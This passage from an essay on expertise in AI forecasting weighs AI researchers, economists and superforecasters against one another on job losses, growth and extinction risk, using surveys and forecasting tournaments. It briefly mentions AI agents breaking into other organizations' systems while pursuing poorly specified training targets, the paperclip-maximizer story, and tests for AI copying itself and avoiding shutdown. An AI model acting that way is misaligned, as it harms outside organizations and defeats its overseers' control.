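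The correlation also doesn't show that learning about safety makes people worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. One part of the survey could have separated cause from effect. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts and then repeated the nine statements. Three of the texts were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to show that the reading had any effect. But an excerpt that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test, and only 87 people got that far.

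The safety researchers knew some of the machine learning concepts slightly less well than the others did, especially Markov random fields. So if unfamiliarity with a field's terms is a sign of trespassing, it counts a little against them too. The survey supports the claim that many AI researchers have not studied the safety literature, but it does not show whether studying it would change their conclusions, which anyone accusing them of trespassing also has to establish.

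### Technical expertise and long-term change

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini, who study government at Georgetown University, question deference to AI experts of either kind. Their example is António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who said in June 2023 that the alarm about AI was loudest among its developers and that the world must take their warnings seriously. Fisher and Severini reply that knowing how today's systems work does not tell anyone whether AGI will transform society. They think that depends on whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or slow down. They note that Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

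The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have long disagreed about how technology grows. Kurzweil believes that technology as a whole improves exponentially. Modis replies that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so it is hard to tell from past data which one is right. Modis's method has sometimes failed too. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92% and is still rising.

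Surveys of experts have the same problem. Bostrom used them in *Superintelligence* to estimate when human-level AI might arrive, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' organizers ran. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of them already believed in accelerating progress, so the surveys may have made a shared assumption look like independent evidence.

They want philosophers, political theorists and historians of technology to take part in the debate, and they blame academics in those subjects for dismissing such questions for decades. This is a good argument against leaving the whole question to engineers. But some of the sceptical arguments they report are technical, such as the claim that a model trained largely on AI-generated text will get worse. It takes a machine learning researcher, not a historian, to test that claim.

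### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

Forecasts about jobs are easier to divide between fields. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In April 2026 LeCun responded that Amodei knew nothing about how technological revolutions affect the labour market. He told people to ignore AI scientists on this subject, including himself, and to listen to economists. He named five, including Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford.

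Amodei's warning combines a claim about what AI will be able to do with a claim about how employers and workers will respond. The claim about capability falls within his field, since his company builds some of the most advanced models and he sees them before the public does. The claim about employers and workers belongs to labour economics. If AI could do most of a junior paralegal's work, a law firm might stop hiring juniors. Or it might cut its prices, attract more clients and hire as many juniors as before, or keep hiring them because it will need senior lawyers in ten years. In a panel discussion recorded in MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, the economist David Autor made the general point that technology automates some work and complements other work.

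Amodei therefore lacks evidence about hiring, wages and demand, and this evidence would affect his conclusion, because the same AI system could lead to mass layoffs or to very few. His best defence would be collaboration, since Anthropic employs economists. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, quotes the head of economics, Peter McCrory, as seeing no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". The headline goes too far, because a lack of effects in July 2026 does not refute a forecast about later years. Still, McCrory's statement is hardly the endorsement from a colleague that Ballantyne has in mind. LeCun's complaint is fair if Amodei is confident about the figures of half and five years, but it has much less force against a warning that such losses are possible.

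LeCun told people not to listen to him about economic history, but he has not followed his own advice. He also said that AI is no different in kind from earlier technologies. He is qualified to say this about how AI works, but in an argument about jobs it implies that employment will adjust as it did after earlier inventions, which is a judgment about economic history.

The economists he recommended are more worried than that remark suggests. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson both backed "We Must Act Now", a statement in which hundreds of economists urged immediate action. In a discussion for the Cato Institute, Ryan Bourne summarized the statement as claiming that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, which could bring great riches but also large-scale job displacement.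 Other signatories ranged from Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz on the left to Tyler Cowen of George Mason University.

The statement's signatories concede that Amodei's general worry is reasonable. As Bourne describes the statement, it does not include Amodei's figure of one half or his five-year deadline, and the words "may" and "could" commit the signatories to very little. Its first claim is about technology, which is outside most economists' expertise. But AI researchers and people from leading AI companies signed it too, so the economists did not have to rely on their own judgment of what AI will be able to do.

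LeCun and Acemoglu also accuse AI company leaders of having a conflict of interest, which is different from lacking expertise. Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, quotes Acemoglu as writing that the interests of AI leaders, whose wealth and influence have grown enormously, differ from those of American workers. An executive with a doctorate in labour economics would have the same conflict, while a philosopher with no money at stake could still know nothing about wages. Studying or finding a collaborator can make up for a lack of competence, but neither removes a financial interest, which calls for disclosure and independent checks. LeCun also has a financial interest, since he now runs an AI company, AMI Labs. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun called Amodei "deluded". This accuses Amodei of error,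 which fits poorly with accusing him of self-interest, because a deluded person believes what he says.

### Economists on what AI can do

The same division applies to economists when they judge the technology. Krugman makes the charge against his own profession, though not in Ballantyne's terms. Introducing an interview with Brynjolfsson in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, he writes that economists in general don't know enough about the technology to make an informed judgment. He adds that technologists aren't great at economics either, and describes Brynjolfsson as one of the few economists who have really invested in understanding information technology.

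This matters most in forecasts of economic growth. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reproduces a chart by the economist Tom Cunningham, who collected published forecasts and divided them between "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". Almost all the economists expect AI's effect on growth to be below 3% a year. The insiders expect much more, in some cases as much as 30%. An economy growing by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, compared with less than three years at 30%.

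The article's author, who doubts that AI will cause explosive growth, thinks the arguments on both sides are too weak to change people's minds, and sees the same difficulty in a 2022 forecasting tournament. One example is a 2026 model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, in which AI can perform a growing share of human tasks, including coming up with new ideas. Depending on the assumptions, growth either passes 20% a year and keeps accelerating or continues as usual. Economists can work out what follows from each assumption, but they need help from people who understand AI to say how many tasks it will be able to do.

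Cunningham's chart may also exaggerate the divide, because it shows the views of people who chose to publish a forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 study, surveyed five groups, including academic economists and employees of AI companies. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and annual growth in US output of 2.5%. On this evidence, the typical AI company employee is much closer to the economists than to the most prominent insiders. But the two comparisons cover somewhat different periods, and some insiders may expect most of the growth to come after 2030.

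The study also asked for conditional forecasts, which Ballantyne would count as part of the economists' own field. The economists predicted that if AI progressed exceptionally fast, growth and inequality could rise sharply and far fewer people would be in the labour force. They gave such fast progress a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results. Only this probability estimate is open to the charge of trespassing, but it has a large effect on how worried anyone should be.

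In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) reply to the insiders. They agree that AI capabilities are already exploding, and link to OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, because new capabilities take a long and unpredictable time to affect the economy. They suggest 4 to 5% as a reasonable baseline, which would already be massive. Amodei has suggested 10 to 15%, and an Anthropic researcher has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario. They could be wrong about the delays, but it would be hard to accuse them of trespassing, because they accept what AI researchers say about AI and argue about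 economics.

Acemoglu is more exposed to the charge because he makes claims about the technology itself. In a 2024 passage that Fisher and Severini quote, he argued that where there is no good information about the desired outcome, AI will mostly learn from what people do and so will not outperform them. An AI that solves a mathematical problem does not refute this, because a proof can be checked, which provides that information. Whether the claim holds for management or medicine depends on training methods, which are part of machine learning.

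In autumn 2026 Acemoglu suggested that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. AI agents had recently broken into other organizations' systems, and he suspected that they were following training targets that no one had fully specified. He described the result as a "brittle house of cards" that is more likely to collapse as people demand more of it. Joshua Gans, another economist, answered that the idea was not new. It underlies Bostrom's story of a machine that destroys humanity to make paperclips, and it is the traditional concern of the AI safety literature. In that literature a system can be both distorted and superintelligent, so a distortion is not evidence that the system is weak.

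Gans does not accuse Acemoglu of trespassing, but a critic could use his objection to make the charge, which requires a specific idea from the other field that would change the conclusion. Acemoglu hedged, writing "if my suspicion is correct". He also proposed confining AI to safe uses, a policy that makes sense whether the systems are brittle or very capable. Gans opposes it because it would restrict experiments, and admits that he is biased, since his own start-up would suffer. He is optimistic that people can learn to manage AI's distortions because they have learned to manage one another's. This optimism is also a guess about the technology, and it assumes that AI systems will be about as easy to correct as people.

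Economists are the experts on one part of the capability question, which is whether AI can do an economist's work. Jason Furman used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which has a staff of about 35. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did under him. He had earlier told a journalist that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" take today's AI systems over 20 staff members who had doctorates or were working toward them. The reaction was generally negative, including from friends and former colleagues. Furman doesn't insist that he is right, and his critics know the work as well as he does. But an engineer who has never prepared a briefing for a president would have trouble judging which of them to believe.

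## The charge against superforecasters, and whether outsiders judge worse

Superforecasters claim to be skilled at estimating probabilities in almost any subject, whereas economists and AI researchers each claim to know a particular one. Most of the scores that support the superforecasters' claim come from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock describe it as a contest between five teams to predict political and economic developments. Tetlock's team planned to use 2,400 volunteers. Each year it called its most accurate 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and had them work together. They stayed accurate in later years, so their success was not just luck.

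Ballantyne asks people who say their skills transfer to show a track record in the new field. Superforecasters earned their record on politics and economics, mostly over periods of less than two years. Ballantyne points out that in experiments even slight changes of subject or setting could stop a skill from transferring. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on forecasting with AI, also warns that superforecasting ability in one domain does not necessarily transfer to others.

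The charge against superforecasters is that they know too little about AI. One who took part in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity later wrote that many of his colleagues suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. When one participant thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect, he pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation, and the problem began to look solvable. That is good evidence of trespassing, because specific knowledge from the other field changed an opinion. But he also saw little sign that either the superforecasters or the experts knew much about AI that he didn't.

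AI experts face the counter-charge that many of them took up the subject because they were already worried, and that they have no training in forecasting. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Selection may also skew forecasters in the other direction, because those who become convinced that AI is dangerous may leave to work on AI safety, and those who remain general forecasters would then be less worried.

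### Tetlock's experts outside their specialties

Tetlock studied how well experts forecast outside their specialties long before anyone asked superforecasters about AI. He recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living, and asked them about regions and topics inside and outside their expertise. By 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts, according to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007). The experts typically estimated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

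Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that experts forecast no more accurately on their own subjects than on others, and that expertise raised their confidence more than their accuracy. They barely beat a rule that gave all three possible outcomes the same probability, and they lost to one that predicted more of the same. Gardner and Tetlock concluded in Cato Unbound that knowledge stops helping forecasters much at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*, and that doctorates and Nobel Prizes add almost nothing beyond that.

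Thinking style did affect accuracy. The people Tetlock called "foxes," who drew on many ideas and readily doubted themselves, forecast better than "hedgehogs," who explained everything with one big theory. He borrowed both names from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes kept this advantage whether they were experts or dilettantes on the subject, according to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research site. This supports superforecasters, since it suggests that good habits of judgment can carry over between subjects.

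Tetlock's results are limited evidence against the idea that people judge worse outside their own field, because the experts hardly beat chance even within it, which left little room to do worse outside. The economist Bryan Caplan, whose objection Collins reports, argued that Tetlock had asked hard questions and that experts might have done much better on easier ones. The experts also stayed fairly close to their own fields, since predicting one country's politics after studying another's is close to near transfer. Some knowledge clearly helped, because undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than the experts. A superforecaster who has never followed AI research may be more like those undergraduates than like the reader of *The Economist*.

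### Comparing a crowd with an expert

Admirers of superforecasters often say that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, although the analysts could read secret reports. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) calls this a misconception. The study behind the claim compared two ways of combining many people's opinions on 139 questions. Tetlock's team used a formula that gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. The analysts traded in an internal prediction market, where prices served as the forecasts. When Tetlock's volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts, and a plain average of their forecasts did notably worse.

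Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's team, conceded part of this. In *comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge that they have no data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts, and that the winning pool mixed superforecasters with ordinary volunteers. They maintain that the pool was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market. They add that a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as such a pool the following year. Superforecasters would therefore plausibly have beaten the analysts, but nobody tested this directly. It is also unclear whether the analysts were experts on the questions they were forecasting. A commenter on the 2022 review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa could have been betting on the price of the rouble.

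Pooling forecasts cancels out errors in different directions, so a crowd usually beats most of its members. A fair test of forecasters against experts therefore has to pool both sides or neither. The 2022 review by technicalities and colleagues found only one study, then unpublished, that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters won by about 3%. The reviewers suspected that expertise might count for more in a complex subject such as machine learning, but they were only 40% confident.

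### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Over four stages they made forecasts, explained them in writing and revised them in teams. The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward people for being right, so on distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. They also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

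The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and even though they could earn money by persuading others. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters.

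Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views when they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This gives some support to the counter-charge against AI experts. But the format also made persuasion difficult. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one participant doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complex subjects.

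Estimates this small also depend heavily on the form of the question. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples, their median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. An institute employee expected tournament participants to be less affected, since most experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much weaker effect could account for part of the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

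### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group that discussed only AI risk, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote to one another and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

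The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

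Each side understood the other well enough to summarize its arguments. They also agreed that AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents.

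If superforecasters doubted AI risk only because they lacked information, they should have changed their minds more after 80 hours of reading and argument. Much of the disagreement was about which comparison to start from and how far to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. Training in machine learning doesn't obviously help with either. However, the institute chose these people because they disagreed, and it found the concerned group through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. We therefore can't infer from the results how an ordinary AI researcher or an undecided forecaster would have responded.

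The institute also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would discover that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

### What had come true by 2025

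By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September. According to its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own domain. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so comparing a pool of superforecasters with a single expert reveals little about expertise.

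Superforecasters did worse on AI. The table shows how much probability each group gave to what actually happened on four questions.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
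| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, since even the experts gave each of these results less than a 50% chance. The four questions are also not independent tests, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all four results.

On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Some of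 their advantage on AI may have come from optimism about the technologies they study rather than from knowing more.

The most direct test of Ballantyne's claim would compare experts' accuracy inside and outside their domains. The tournament distinguished domain experts from other experts on each question, but the institute's summary of the scores gives no separate result for experts outside their domain. If they were one of the groups it compared, they must have done about as well as everyone else, because the scores were so close. There were also few domain experts to compare them with, only five to seven on some AI questions, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, a companion article about the tournament.

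Another test gives the charge more support. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt himself and from Metaculus, a forecasting site that anyone can join. So knowing about AI seems to help, but people can evidently learn enough without becoming AI researchers.

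### From benchmarks to catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on any long-run risk. The worried experts therefore can't support their views on extinction by pointing out that they were less surprised by AI progress, and superforecasters can't claim that accurate people are less worried. Some forecasters with excellent records, including a group called Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the typical superforecaster. The tournament had only 38 questions, few of them about AI, so it could have missed a modest correlation.

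Forecasting a benchmark score mostly means judging how fast a trend will continue. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a formula that extended current trends, much as Tetlock's experts had failed decades earlier. They also failed to beat a formula that assumed no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who always expects the world to stay roughly as it is can earn good scores for years, but those scores are very weak evidence of how well that person would foresee an unprecedented disaster.

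Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recognized this problem before the tournament began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they write that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for distant ones. Weather forecasters are well calibrated because they find out within days whether they were right, but nobody can practice that way on human extinction.

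If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, that will provide little evidence about which group forecasts better, and a rough calculation suggests that one mathematics competition has already provided more. An outcome favours the forecast that gave it the higher probability, by the ratio of the two probabilities. The gold-medal result favoured the experts, who gave it 8.6%, over the superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%, by almost 4 to 1. The absence of an AI-caused extinction by 2100 would favour the superforecasters, who put the risk at 0.38%, over the experts, who put it at 3%, by only about 1.03 to 1 (99.62% to 97%).

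Extinction also depends on things that benchmarks don't measure, such as whether governments would respond in time, and a good record on political questions is relevant there. But the superforecasters' low estimate in 2022 depended partly on how fast they expected AI to advance, the subject on which their record is weakest. When the organizers told them to assume that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk. The sceptics in the 2023 project, however, expected very powerful AI this century and still put the risk near 0.1%. Correcting superforecasters' views about the technology would probably raise their estimates somewhat, but not close to those of the most worried experts.
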